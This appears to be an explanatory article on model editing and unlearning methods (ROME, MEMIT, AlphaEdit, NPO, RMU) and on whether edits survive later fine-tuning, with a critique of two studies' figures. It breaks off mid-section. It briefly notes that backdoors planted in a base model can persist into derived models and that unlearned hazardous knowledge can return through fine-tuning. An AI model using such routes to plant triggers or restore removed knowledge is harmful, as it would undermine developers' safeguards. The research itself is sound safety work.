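# Do knowledge edits made to base models survive later fine-tuning?

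## How facts are edited or unlearned, and what later training can do to the change

A language model learns facts from its training text and stores them in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Some of those facts are wrong, some become outdated, and some, such as a stranger's phone number or a step in making a pathogen, are ones its developer would rather it did not have. Retraining the whole model to fix a few facts costs far too much, so researchers have developed cheaper ways to change a trained model. Knowledge editing alters a small part of the weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact and keeps its other answers. Unlearning removes knowledge. An edit has a target answer set in advance, as *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out, while unlearning need not supply a replacement.

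Edited models are usually trained further. The developer may teach the model to follow instructions, or a customer may train it on something else, quite possibly without knowing about the edit. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) gives a simple example. Someone edits a model to complete "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Apple". Someone else then fine-tunes it on text that doesn't contain the subject, the relation or the new answer. The edit can disappear even though nothing in the new text contradicts it.

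### From base model to product

Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of general text. The result is a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), most commonly instruction tuning, then trains it on example prompts with written answers. Preference training uses judgments about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically train a second model to predict those judgments and reward the language model for answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without that second model. After release, a hospital or a software company may fine-tune the model again for its own task, which is called downstream fine-tuning.

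Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but many users choose a method that needs fewer resources. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. To a d×d matrix W it adds a product BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. With d = 4096 and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers per matrix instead of 16.8 million. A variant called DoRA splits each matrix into a magnitude and a direction, then trains the magnitude directly and the direction through a LoRA-style addition.

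Whether people want a change to survive later training depends on the change, and *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases. If fine-tuning destroys a useful correction, someone has to edit every fine-tuned version again. If edits persist, an attacker who edits a bias, misinformation or a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) into a base model may also have put it into the models that other people build from it.

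Unlearning raises a similar problem. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that providers should remove hazardous knowledge before they serve a model, because a model without the knowledge cannot reveal it even when a user gets past its refusals. This protection lasts only if later training does not restore the knowledge. A company that serves its model over the internet can partly address this by running the unlearning step after a customer's fine-tuning, but a developer who publishes the weights cannot.

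### Where a fact sits in the weights

Most of the editing methods below assume the same account of how a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, stores facts. A transformer passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to this vector the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP), which processes each token separately. The model computes its prediction from the final vector.

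Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the feed-forward layer as a memory. Leaving out some constant terms, the layer computes

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Each row of the matrix K is a key, and the layer multiplies the input x by every key to get a matching score. The function f sets negative scores to zero, and the output is the sum of the rows of V, the values, weighted by the resulting scores. Geva and colleagues retrieved the training sentences that activated a given key most strongly and had people look for patterns. One key responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and another to text about television shows. A typical input activates hundreds of these key-value pairs in a layer at once, so it would be misleading to picture each fact as stored in a single row.

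*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) takes a coarser view, which editing methods mostly use. It treats the whole vector of activations inside the layer as a single key k, and the second matrix alone, now written W, as the memory. Multiplying W by k gives the value v = Wk. For a prompt about the Space Needle, k represents the Space Needle and v contains what the model has stored about it, including that it is in Seattle.

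Causal tracing determined which layer to edit. The model first ran on a factual prompt, then ran again with noise on the subject's name, which made its answer wrong. Further noisy runs each restored one internal state, to show which states brought the right answer back. Restoring the feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject's name, was especially effective.

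This is still the field's working assumption (*Beyond Local Edits* (2026) starts from it, for example), but it is a simplified picture of how the model works. A successful edit at one location does not show that the original fact was stored only there. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), an overview of unlearning research, cites experiments in which unlearning worked equally well on randomly chosen regions of the weights.

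### Writing a new fact into the matrix

The editing method of Meng, Bau and colleagues is ROME, for rank-one model editing. Suppose v\* is the value that would make the model give the new answer. The aim is a new matrix W′ with W′k = v\*, and the simplest one is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The bracketed term is the error, the value the layer should return minus the value it returns now. Multiplying by kᵀ ties the correction to the key. Multiplying both sides by k reduces the fraction to v\* − Wk, so the edited layer returns v\* for k. For any other key q, the output changes by the same error vector times (kᵀq)/(kᵀk). The edit therefore leaves the output for q unchanged if q is at right angles to k, but changes it if the two overlap, even when that change is unintended.

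Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, write ROME in this form and say that it has no explicit mechanism for preserving other facts. That is fair for the simple formula, but the original method has one. It estimates a matrix C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys collected from Wikipedia text, so C records the directions that keys commonly use. It replaces kᵀ with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ in the numerator and the denominator, which steers the change towards directions that few other keys use. If C is the identity matrix, this reduces to the simple formula.

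To find k, the full method runs the subject's name through the model after each of about fifty short random prefixes and averages the activations. To find v\*, it uses gradient descent to search for a vector that, when substituted for the layer's output, makes the model predict the new answer. A penalty discourages changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after the edit moves it to Paris.

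*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts at once. It stacks the new keys as columns of a matrix K₁ and the corresponding errors as columns of R, then solves a least-squares problem to get the weight change Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹. C₀ represents the keys already in use, and a larger C₀ protects old facts at the expense of new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that MEMIT relaxes ROME's exact fit to one new fact into a best fit over all the new facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. It edits them from the bottom up, with each layer correcting an equal share of the error, and recomputes the activations every time because a change in layer 3 alters what layer 4 receives.

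In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) constrain the update more tightly. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀, find the directions along which those keys have almost no component, and build a projection matrix P onto them. They then allow only updates of the form ΔP. If PK₀ were exactly 0, then (W + ΔP)K₀ would equal WK₀, and the layer would return the same values for the preserved keys as before, however large the edit. In practice PK₀ is only approximately 0, because P includes every direction whose eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01. Suresh and Hariharan add that the guarantee covers only one fixed sample of keys. It also concerns only the edit's effect on other facts, so it does not protect the edit when the model is trained further.

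MEND (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *Fast Model Editing at Scale*) instead starts from the gradient, the weight change that one ordinary fine-tuning step on the corrected answer would make. For a single token, that gradient is the product of two vectors, δuᵀ, where u is the input to the layer and δ is the error signal at its output. MEND trains auxiliary networks to turn u and δ into better versions, ũ and δ̃, and subtracts a multiple of δ̃ũᵀ from the weights. These networks can be small because they work with two vectors instead of a full matrix. Their training uses many example edits and two losses. One rewards the right answer to a rephrased question, and the other penalises any change in the model's predictions on an unrelated question.

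Plain fine-tuning on the new fact is also an editing method. Researchers long used it as a weak baseline, but Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that earlier work ran it badly by training on each fact to completion before moving to the next.

The objectives of ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND include no term for making edits survive later fine-tuning. AlphaEdit comes closest, with a penalty that protects earlier edits from later ones. The mathematics therefore gives no particular reason to expect edits either to last or to vanish.

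Researchers measure edit success, the share of edited facts for which the model gives the new answer or ranks it above the old one. On CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements, an edit usually counts as a success if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. On zsRE, a question-answering dataset, the new answer has to be the model's top prediction, which is a harder test.

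### Taking knowledge out

Unlearning starts with a forget set, the text or questions whose influence should be removed, and usually a retain set, a sample of what the model should keep. The ideal result is the model the developer would have gotten by training from scratch without the forget set. Retraining is too expensive at scale, so unlearning methods try to approximate that model instead.

The obvious way to unlearn a fact is gradient ascent, which tries to undo the learning by raising the model's prediction loss on the forget set, where normal training would lower it. But the loss has no upper limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the updates do not weaken once the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer, so the weights keep changing and the model ends up writing gibberish. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while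 also lowering it on the retain set, with a coefficient λ to set the balance.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues propose, borrows from DPO. DPO trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. NPO keeps only the rejected half and treats every item in the forget set as a rejected answer. Write ρ for the probability the current model gives that answer divided by the probability the original model gave it. The loss is the average of

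(2/β) log(1 + ρ^β)

where β is a setting chosen in advance. Differentiating shows what this buys. The NPO gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight, 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β). At the start ρ = 1 and the weight is 1, so the two methods take the same step. With β = 1, by the time the answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability the weight is about 0.02, and NPO has nearly stopped pushing. As β goes to zero the brake disappears and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

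RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) leaves the answers alone and goes for the activations. It comes from the WMDP paper of Li and colleagues, where it also goes by the name CUT; WMDP itself is a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Ren and colleagues write its loss as

‖h(x_f) − cu‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

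averaged over forget texts x_f and retain texts x_r. Here h is the model's activation vector at a chosen layer, h₀ is the same vector in the original model, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. The first term drags activations on the forbidden topic towards a meaningless point, so that later layers have nothing useful to work with. The second holds activations on everything else where they were.

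Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by whether they are designed to remove knowledge or to suppress it. They class gradient ascent and NPO as removal methods and RMU as a suppression method. But they doubt that the removal methods remove knowledge, and they note that unlearning through LoRA cannot erase knowledge stored in the original weights, because LoRA doesn't change those weights.

### Four outcomes in a two-by-two matrix

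A toy example shows what later training can do to all this. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and let the first output be the score for the old answer and the second the score for the new one. The larger score wins. (In a real model v is a long vector that later layers still have to process, so this is a simplification.) Let W be the identity matrix and let the subject's key be k = (1, 0). Then Wk = (1, 0), and the old answer wins. The edit asks for v\* = (0, 1). The error is (−1, 1), kᵀk is 1, and ROME's simple formula gives

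W′ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

with the rows listed in order. Now W′k = (0, 1), and the new answer wins.

If later fine-tuning changes only what the matrix does to the key (0, 1), the output at the edited key k is still (0, 1), and the edit is **retained**. This would be the usual result if fine-tuning data used keys quite unlike k, but real keys overlap, so retention can't safely be assumed.

Suppose instead that the training adds (0.6, −0.6) to the matrix's output at k. The output becomes (0.6, 0.4) and the old answer wins. The edit is now partly **erased**. Undoing it completely would have taken (1, −1), so 60% of it is gone. If the training had added only (0.4, −0.4), the output would be (0.4, 0.6). The new answer still wins, so the edit would get a perfect score on a test that checks only which answer wins, even though 40% of the change is lost. Edit success can therefore stay high for some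 time while the edit is being erased, and then drop quickly.

The third possibility is that later training leaves W′ unchanged. Because every layer adds to the same running vector, another component can learn to add (1.2, 0) when this subject comes up. The total is then (1.2, 1), and the model gives the old answer again. The edit is **rerouted**, meaning that it is still in the weights but other parts of the model override it. Asking the model questions cannot distinguish this from erasure. Someone would have to inspect the matrix, or switch off the other component and see whether the new answer returns.

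LoRA is slightly harder to classify. If it adds BA to the edited matrix and BA contributes (0.6, −0.6) at k, the layer behaves exactly as it would after full fine-tuning with the same effect, so it makes sense to count this as partial erasure. However, the saved original weights still contain the intact edit, and removing BA recovers it.

The fourth outcome mostly concerns unlearning. The unedited matrix returns (1, 0) at k. If an unlearning method trains some other component to add (−1.2, 0) whenever k appears, the total is (−0.2, 0), so the old answer no longer wins and the model looks as if it has forgotten the fact. But the matrix still holds it. If later fine-tuning on an unrelated subject happens to halve what that component adds, to (−0.6, 0), the total becomes (0.4, 0) and the old answer returns. The knowledge was **masked**, meaning that the unlearning step had only hidden it. The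 sums resemble those for rerouting, except that here the later training exposes what an earlier intervention hid, rather than hiding an edit.

Relearning is the return of unlearned knowledge during later fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning data contain that knowledge, its return is only weak evidence that it was still in the model, because a model that never had it could learn it from the same data. Benign relearning, in which the model recovers the knowledge after training on data that do not contain it, is stronger evidence.

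## Thousands of edited facts after ordinary fine-tuning

In the two-by-two example, a small later change left edit success at 100% and a slightly larger one reduced it to zero. In a real model with thousands of edits, some will be close to that threshold and others far from it, so we need to measure the share that survives a normal fine-tuning run. Cheng and colleagues did this in 254 configurations. They edited 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts into GPT2-XL (1.6 billion parameters, from 2019), GPT-J (6 billion), Llama 2 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Most runs used MEMIT or AlphaEdit, and a few used MEND. They then fine-tuned the edited models with LoRA, DoRA or full fine-tuning and tested the edits again. They also fine-tuned unedited copies, which are essential for interpreting the results.

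The main fine-tuning data were 170,000 commonsense questions from eight collections, nearly all multiple-choice. The models trained on them for two or three passes in batches of 64, which is roughly 5,300 to 8,000 weight updates. This is more like a customer adapting a model to a narrow task than a developer turning a base model into an assistant, and none of the runs used preference training. All the models were base models except Llama 3.1, which had already been instruction-tuned.

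*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (Cheng, 2025) has three preprint versions: the first dated 8 November 2025, a second that the authors withdrew, and a third dated 7 December. An earlier text of the study, titled *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reports 232 configurations in its abstract and covers only MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The later text adds MEND, a second fine-tuning dataset and an analysis of activations. Both texts give the same main success rates and share several mistakes in the tables, some of which affect the conclusions.

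### Two datasets with different tests

CounterFact has 21,890 pairs of statements, one true and one false, with several rewordings of each prompt. One edit changes the official religion of Edwin of Northumbria from Christianity to Islam. The test only checks whether the new answer ranks above the old one, so this edit would pass even if the model's top answer were a third religion.

The study uses 19,086 zsRE questions about real facts, each with one reworded version. For these questions, the target is the answer that the dataset gives as correct. The stricter top-prediction test must give partial credit, most likely for each token of the answer. With 100 edits, scoring whole answers as pass or fail would produce only whole percentages, but Cheng and colleagues report figures such as 88.79%.

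Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, describe the usual evaluation, which gives the model the correct beginning of the answer and checks whether it predicts the next token. On their sample of zsRE questions, an unedited Llama 3 model scored 18.10% when it had to write the answer by itself and 45.74% with this help. After editing with AlphaEdit, it scored 78.00% by itself and 96.16% with the help.

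An unedited model might score nearly 50% on zsRE, so a score of 50% after fine-tuning does not mean that half the edits survived. CounterFact has the same problem to a smaller degree, because an unedited model sometimes assigns the false statement a higher probability than the true one.

### Full fine-tuning is not always worse than LoRA

The table gives edit success (%) on zsRE for models with 1,000 edits. The "unedited" column is the original model's score before any fine-tuning.

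| Model and editing method | Unedited | After editing | Then LoRA | Then DoRA | Then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 23.47 | 99.10 | 84.53 | 85.31 | 98.74 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 23.47 | 99.31 | 84.74 | 81.70 | 98.98 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 32.80 | 77.85 | 43.51 | 45.18 | 81.22 |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 32.80 | 93.13 | 54.52 | 55.11 | 24.74 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 45.61 | 51.38 | 46.52 | 46.00 | 10.22 |
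| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 45.61 | 93.23 | 50.45 | 51.53 | 24.36 |

Cheng and colleagues measure the loss as the drop in success divided by success before fine-tuning. By this measure, GPT-J loses 15% of its MEMIT edits after LoRA, and Llama 2 loses 46% of its AlphaEdit edits. Subtracting the scores of unedited models makes the difference between the two much larger. In GPT-J, editing added 76 points to the score, and after LoRA the edited model still scored 61 points higher than an unedited model with the same fine-tuning, so about four fifths of the gain survived. In Llama 2, the gain fell from 48 points to under 4, a loss of more than nine tenths.

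Edits to the same kind of Llama 2 model appear to survive better on CounterFact. Success fell from 99.10% to 52.40% after fine-tuning, while an unedited model scores about 11%. Roughly half the gain survived, presumably because the new answer only has to be more likely than the old one.

The paper concludes that full fine-tuning damages edits more than LoRA or DoRA does, but this result depends on Llama 2. Averaged over the three models in the table and all three edit counts, the reported zsRE loss is 38.10% for full fine-tuning and just under 30% for LoRA and DoRA. Without Llama 2, the average loss is 20% for full fine-tuning and 33% for both LoRA and DoRA. Full fine-tuning reduced edit success by 74% in Llama 2 but by only 4.5% in GPT-J, where the loss for LoRA was 22% when recalculated from the success rates.

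GPT2-XL's average also combines opposite results. Full fine-tuning slightly raised the scores of its MEMIT edits but lowered those of its AlphaEdit edits to about the level of an unedited model. With 100 AlphaEdit edits, the scores after full fine-tuning match those of the unedited, fully fine-tuned model to two decimals on all three zsRE measures (the original prompt, the reworded prompt and unrelated facts). Either the training removed every trace of the edits or the evaluation loaded the wrong model.

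Full fine-tuning probably damaged Llama 2's knowledge in general rather than its edits specifically. Before fine-tuning, the unedited model preferred CounterFact's false answers 11% of the time, and it preferred the true answer on 91% of related facts that edits are supposed to leave alone. LoRA hardly changed either number, but full fine-tuning moved them to 45% and 50%, so the model's choices between true and false answers were close to chance. An edit can't be expected to survive in a model that has lost this much of its ordinary knowledge.

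The models also learned less from full fine-tuning than from LoRA. On the commonsense tasks, unedited GPT-J averaged 37% after full fine-tuning and 64% after LoRA, and unedited Llama 2 averaged 55% and 80%. GPT-J's edits may therefore have survived full fine-tuning partly because that training was less effective. A fairer test would train each model to the same task score with both methods and then count the surviving edits.

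LoRA and DoRA remove similar shares of edits. Cheng and colleagues write that DoRA removes slightly more, but the two column headings in their table of losses are swapped. The underlying success rates give a loss of about 30% for LoRA and 29% for DoRA. Even that small gap is doubtful, because for two models with 100 AlphaEdit edits, the scores before and after DoRA are identical on every measure, which looks like a copying error.

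The Llama 3.1 results are best left out because the scores in the preprint's appendix can't be raw success rates. One is −2.31%, and another is 92.12% on 100 CounterFact edits, where only whole percentages are possible. Nearly all the LoRA scores in that table end in .12, across different datasets and edit counts. The remaining evidence comes from three older models.

### More edits, other editors and other training data

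Larger batches of edits were usually more fragile. After LoRA fine-tuning, GPT-J lost 10% of its edit success on zsRE with 100 MEMIT edits, 15% with 1,000 and 31% with 10,000. GPT2-XL lost 27%, 44% and 68%. One plausible reason is that MEMIT has to compromise between more facts, so each new answer has a smaller lead over the alternatives and a smaller disturbance can reverse it. The study did not measure those leads.

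This effect is harder to see on CounterFact. With 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, LoRA fine-tuning lowered success on CounterFact only from 99.10% to 94.34%, but success on reworded prompts fell from 88.66% to 76.27%. An edit can apparently keep working for its original wording while weakening for other phrasings.

The paper also concludes that AlphaEdit's edits are easier to remove than MEMIT's. The clearest support comes from Llama 2 with 1,000 CounterFact edits, where LoRA fine-tuning lowered MEMIT's score from 100% to 94% and AlphaEdit's from 99.10% to 52.40%. (These figures are from the appendix, because the main table repeats Llama 2's zsRE figures in the MEMIT row for CounterFact.) The zsRE comparison at 1,000 edits is much less informative, because MEMIT had raised Llama 2's score by only 6 points, which left little for fine-tuning to remove.

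AlphaEdit appears more fragile than MEMIT only in Llama 2, and in GPT2-XL under full fine-tuning. In GPT-J with 1,000 edits, the two methods do about equally well. In GPT2-XL, full fine-tuning destroyed AlphaEdit's edits but not MEMIT's, while LoRA removed a smaller share of AlphaEdit's success than of MEMIT's at both 1,000 and 10,000 zsRE edits.

MEND was tested only with DoRA fine-tuning. On zsRE, edit success fell by 17 to 19 percentage points in every model and at both edit counts, for example from 68.32% to 49.77% in GPT-J with 1,000 edits. On CounterFact, the reported success was below 1% even before fine-tuning, which is too low to measure a decline.

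Cheng and colleagues also repeated six configurations with HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, in place of the commonsense questions. They report lower edit success throughout and suggest that knowledge-rich training data may do more damage, or that their settings did not suit the new data. Two of the six comparisons use commonsense scores that belong to other configurations. Of the remaining four, three show a larger loss with HotpotQA and one shows no loss with either dataset. The largest difference was for GPT-J with 100 MEMIT edits, where edit success was 75.56% with HotpotQA and 89.87% with the commonsense questions. These results hint that HotpotQA does more damage, but four runs are not enough to tell whether the cause is the content of the data or the training settings.

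Edits also affect later training. In 122 of 144 cases, the edited model did worse on the commonsense tasks after fine-tuning than the unedited model did. The worst case was Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact, which averaged 36% after LoRA, compared with 80% for the unedited model. Edits were lost even when fine-tuning succeeded. With DoRA, the same edited model averaged 80% on the tasks, but edit success still fell to 56.90%.

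### What happens to individual edits

The success rate can stay the same after fine-tuning even if some edits stop working, because others may start to work. The edit flip ratio is meant to detect this, and is based on the number of edits that worked before fine-tuning but failed afterward. In the paper's text, this number is divided by the number of edits that worked before fine-tuning, but in its formula it is divided by the total number of edits. The two versions give nearly the same result when almost every edit works before fine-tuning.

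Unfortunately, the published ratios cannot be right. Take the formula's version, and let a be the share of edits that work before fine-tuning, b the share that work after, f the share that flip to failure and g the share that flip to success. Then

b = a − f + g

Since g can't be negative, f is at least a − b. Since every flipped edit is now a failure, f is at most 1 − b. For GPT-J with 10,000 MEMIT edits on CounterFact, b after LoRA is 94.34%, so at most 5.66% of the edits can have flipped, but the paper reports 22.39%. For 10,000 AlphaEdit edits followed by DoRA, success fell by 16.87 points, so at least 16.87% of the edits must have flipped, but the paper reports 0.46%. The measure is a good idea, but we can't tell from the reported values how many edits flipped.

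The examples are more useful. Cheng and colleagues sort them by hand into four categories:

- A **stable** edit works before and after fine-tuning. GPT-style models that learned the false fact about Edwin of Northumbria still answered "Islam" afterwards.
- An **erased** edit works at first and then fails. An edit moved the origin of the television show Savdhaan India from India to Poland, and fine-tuning brought back "India".
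- An **emergent** edit fails at first and works after fine-tuning. An edit was supposed to make French the native language of Symeon of Polotsk. The edited model still answered "Russian", and the fine-tuned one answered "French".
- An **impossible** edit never works. The target for one cricketer's date of birth was 12 May 1977, and the model answered 1 May 1977 both before and after fine-tuning.

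When fine-tuning erases an edit, the model does not always return to its original answer. The original model completed "Laurent Cars was employed in" with "Paris", and the edit changed this to "Philadelphia". After fine-tuning, the model answered "London". When asked which family Ramalinaceae belongs to, the model went from "Lamiales" to the edited answer "Lecanorales" and then to "Ramalinaceae", which repeats the name in the question.

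The answer "London" suggests that fine-tuning did not just subtract the edit from the weights, which should have brought back "Paris". Fine-tuning may have weakened the edit without restoring the old association, or another part of the model may now supply a likely city. CounterFact's test might not detect the change, because the edit still passes if "Philadelphia" ranks above "Paris", regardless of where "London" ranks.

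Cheng and colleagues propose that edits last longer when their targets are frequent words. Their stable examples have targets such as "English", "Islam" and "piano", while "Lecanorales" is rare, and they notice that a model often outputs a common word of the same kind after an edit is lost. This is a conjecture from chosen examples, and the edits to "Poland" and "Philadelphia" disappeared even though those words are common too. Testing it would require counting how often each target occurs in ordinary text and checking whether that frequency predicts survival across all the edits, preferably among edits that started with similar margins.

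### Shifts in the activations

To look for a cause, Cheng and colleagues compared activations in the original, edited and fine-tuned models. They measured how far the activations shift in each layer and whether the shifts from different interventions point the same way. A directional similarity of 1 means that two shifts point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

On average, the shift was larger after editing and fine-tuning than after editing alone, rising from 0.04 to 0.16 in GPT2-XL, from 0.14 to 0.21 in GPT-J and from 0.21 to 0.24 in Llama 2. In GPT2-XL, the direction of the combined shift was much more similar to that of fine-tuning alone (0.29) than to that of editing alone (0.05). In GPT-J, it was more similar to that of editing (0.20) than to that of fine-tuning (0.12). This fits the success rates, since GPT-J kept its edits best. One could read this as fine-tuning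 having the greater effect on activations in GPT2-XL and editing having the greater effect in GPT-J.

The reported numbers are too unreliable to give that reading much support. For GPT-J, the average shift after editing is reported as 0.14, but the smallest shift in any layer as 0.16. For Llama 2, one average similarity is reported as 0.09, with a minimum of 0.44. Both pairs are impossible, because an average can't be lower than the minimum. Comparing stable edits with erased ones would give more direct evidence, but the paper's text and figure caption contradict each other about which pattern belongs to which group. Even accurate measurements would show only that shifts and losses occur together. Showing that the shift causes the loss would require an intervention, such as restoring the pre-fine-tuning activations and checking whether the edited answer returns.

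### Does the null space make AlphaEdit fragile?

According to the paper, AlphaEdit loses edits because they occupy the null space, the directions that the preserved facts hardly use, and later fine-tuning is not restricted to those directions. The study did not test this explanation, and the mathematics gives reasons both for and against it.

Let k be the key for an edited fact and e the correction that the layer has to add to its output. AlphaEdit can use only Pk, the part of the key that lies in the permitted directions. The smallest weight change that produces e is

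e(Pk)ᵀ / |Pk|²

Now suppose that fine-tuning changes an earlier layer, so that the key arrives as k + d. The edited matrix adds

e(1 + (Pk)ᵀd / |Pk|²)

If the key k shifts by d in the worst direction, the correction is off by a fraction |d|/|Pk|, compared with |d|/|k| for ROME's simple formula. Pk is shorter than k because it is only part of k. If it is a third as long, the same shift can make the error three times as large. This would fit with Cheng and colleagues' finding that edits also weakened when only the layers without edits were trained.

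The opposite argument is that the null space should be a fairly safe place to put an edit. Fine-tuning's weight updates depend on the incoming keys, as the gradient formula behind MEND shows. If those keys resemble the Wikipedia keys that AlphaEdit protects, they have almost no component in the permitted directions. The updates would then barely change the edited part of the matrix, and the shifts d might also be small in those directions.

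Which effect is larger depends on the length of Pk and on how far the keys move within the permitted directions. Both can be measured by running the edited facts through the model before and after fine-tuning, applying P to the keys and comparing the results. This comparison would be especially informative in GPT-J and Llama 2, because AlphaEdit's edits mostly survived LoRA in GPT-J with 1,000 facts and mostly failed in Llama 2, even though the null-space constraint was used in both.

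## Edited facts compared with facts learned in pretraining

Fine-tuning also makes a model forget some of what it learned in pretraining, so the loss of edits should be compared with the loss of pretrained facts. If a run erases a third of each, edits are no more fragile than ordinary knowledge. Wen and Zhang made this comparison with 50 edited facts and 100 pretrained ones, mostly in GPT2-XL.

Both sets come from CounterFact and have no subject, relation or answer in common. Wen and Zhang kept only facts that the model predicted fairly confidently, with the true answer at least 10 percentage points more probable than the runner-up. The true answer's probability averaged about 41% in both sets, and the runner-up's about 9%. They then edited the 50 facts to false answers. The model passed the test only if the first token it wrote, after skipping filler such as "the", matched the target. This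 is stricter than CounterFact's usual ranking test.

The study used four editing methods. One was plain fine-tuning of a single feed-forward matrix in layer 1. ROME edited layer 6, and MEMIT edited layers 3 to 8. MALMEN edited layers 43 to 48, at the top of the model. Like MEND, it uses an auxiliary network to turn gradients into edits, but it combines them by least squares. MEMIT wrote ten facts at a time. The other methods wrote one fact into a fresh copy of the model, so most of the edited models contained a single false fact when the later training began, and every edit worked at that point.

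The later training used four kinds of data:

| Later training | Examples | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| Web text from Common Crawl | 60,000 | Loss below 3.1 |
| True CounterFact statements that the model had got wrong | 3,000 | Accuracy above 70% |
| Film reviews, classified as positive or negative | 25,000 | Accuracy above 95% |
| Instructions with written answers | 10,000 | Loss below 1.7 |

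The last threshold comes from the appendix, while the main text gives 2.5. Wen and Zhang also removed training texts that shared content words with the test prompts or their true answers, so the new data should not have contradicted the edits or refreshed the pretrained facts. The stopping points make the runs comparable in how much the model learned, but not in how far its weights moved.

### Pretrained facts stay near 80%

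Editing lowered the score on the pretrained facts from 100% to about 80%, and none of the four kinds of later training lowered it much further. The edited facts started at 100% and mostly ended below the pretrained ones. ROME and MEMIT edits did worst after training on web text, film reviews and instruction data, with MEMIT below ROME. MALMEN edits ended about level with the pretrained facts after those three kinds of training, but below them after training on CounterFact statements.

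Wen and Zhang repeated the instruction-tuning run on Llama 3 8B, with 100,000 examples and a stricter stopping point. Afterwards 37.4% of the ROME edits still worked, along with 63.4% of the edits made by single-layer fine-tuning and 81.5% of MALMEN's. The pretrained facts scored between 82% and 83%. With 50 edits, the sampling error on the two lower figures is about 13 points either way, so ROME's deficit is too large to be chance. (Each share of 50 edits should be a multiple of 2%, so these are presumably averages over several runs.)

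Wen and Zhang point out that MALMEN's near tie is less impressive than it looks. Its edits fell from 100% to 81.5% during instruction tuning. The pretrained facts had already dropped to about 80% when the model was edited, and they lost nothing more during the tuning.

That early drop is odd because one ROME edit should not change the answers to a fifth of unrelated facts, and the drop was about the same for every editing method. Fine-tuning a model that had never been edited also left the pretrained facts at a similar level. Perhaps about a fifth of the chosen facts were so weakly learned that almost any change to the weights would change the answers, while the rest were robust. Checking whether the same facts failed each time would show whether this is right.

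Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern with far more edits. They also tested related facts that CounterFact edits should not change. In Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, LoRA nearly halved edit success but lowered the score on related facts only from 84% to 81%. In GPT2-XL with 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, edit success fell from 93% to 54% after fine-tuning, while the score on related facts rose from 65% to 72%. The model had scored 69% on related facts before editing, so fine-tuning probably undid some of the edits' side effects along with the edits.

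### A confident edit can still disappear quickly

In Wen and Zhang's experiments, the model gave the new answer a probability above 99% after a ROME edit, far higher than for the pretrained facts. Yet it was the edits that failed after fine-tuning. A high output probability evidently doesn't mean that a fact can tolerate much change in the weights.

The Windows Mobile example shows how fast this can happen. The original model gave "Microsoft" 25.8%, and ROME raised "Apple" to 99.2%. After 0.4 of a pass through the web text, which is fewer than 100 weight updates, "Apple" was down to 29.7%. By 0.8 of a pass "Intel" had overtaken it, and after two passes the top three answers were "Intel", "Nokia" and "Google". "Microsoft" never came back into the top three. (The example would have failed the study's own filter, since "Nokia" was originally less than 6 points behind "Microsoft".)

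The average over all 50 ROME edits showed the same pattern. The edited answer quickly became less likely, other answers of the same kind became more likely, and the original answer stayed improbable. Wen and Zhang take this as a sign that ROME is good at erasing the old fact. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning leaves the edited layer's output between the old value and the new one. The values for two technology companies presumably have a lot in common, so a mixture could still indicate a technology company without indicating which one. One could test this by comparing the layer's output after fine-tuning with both values.

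### Edited, or just false?

Wen and Zhang's explanation is that a model learns a pretrained fact from many wordings and stores it across several layers, while an edit stores its fact in one place and relies on one wording. If that place or the key used to reach it changes, the model has no other copy of the edited fact.

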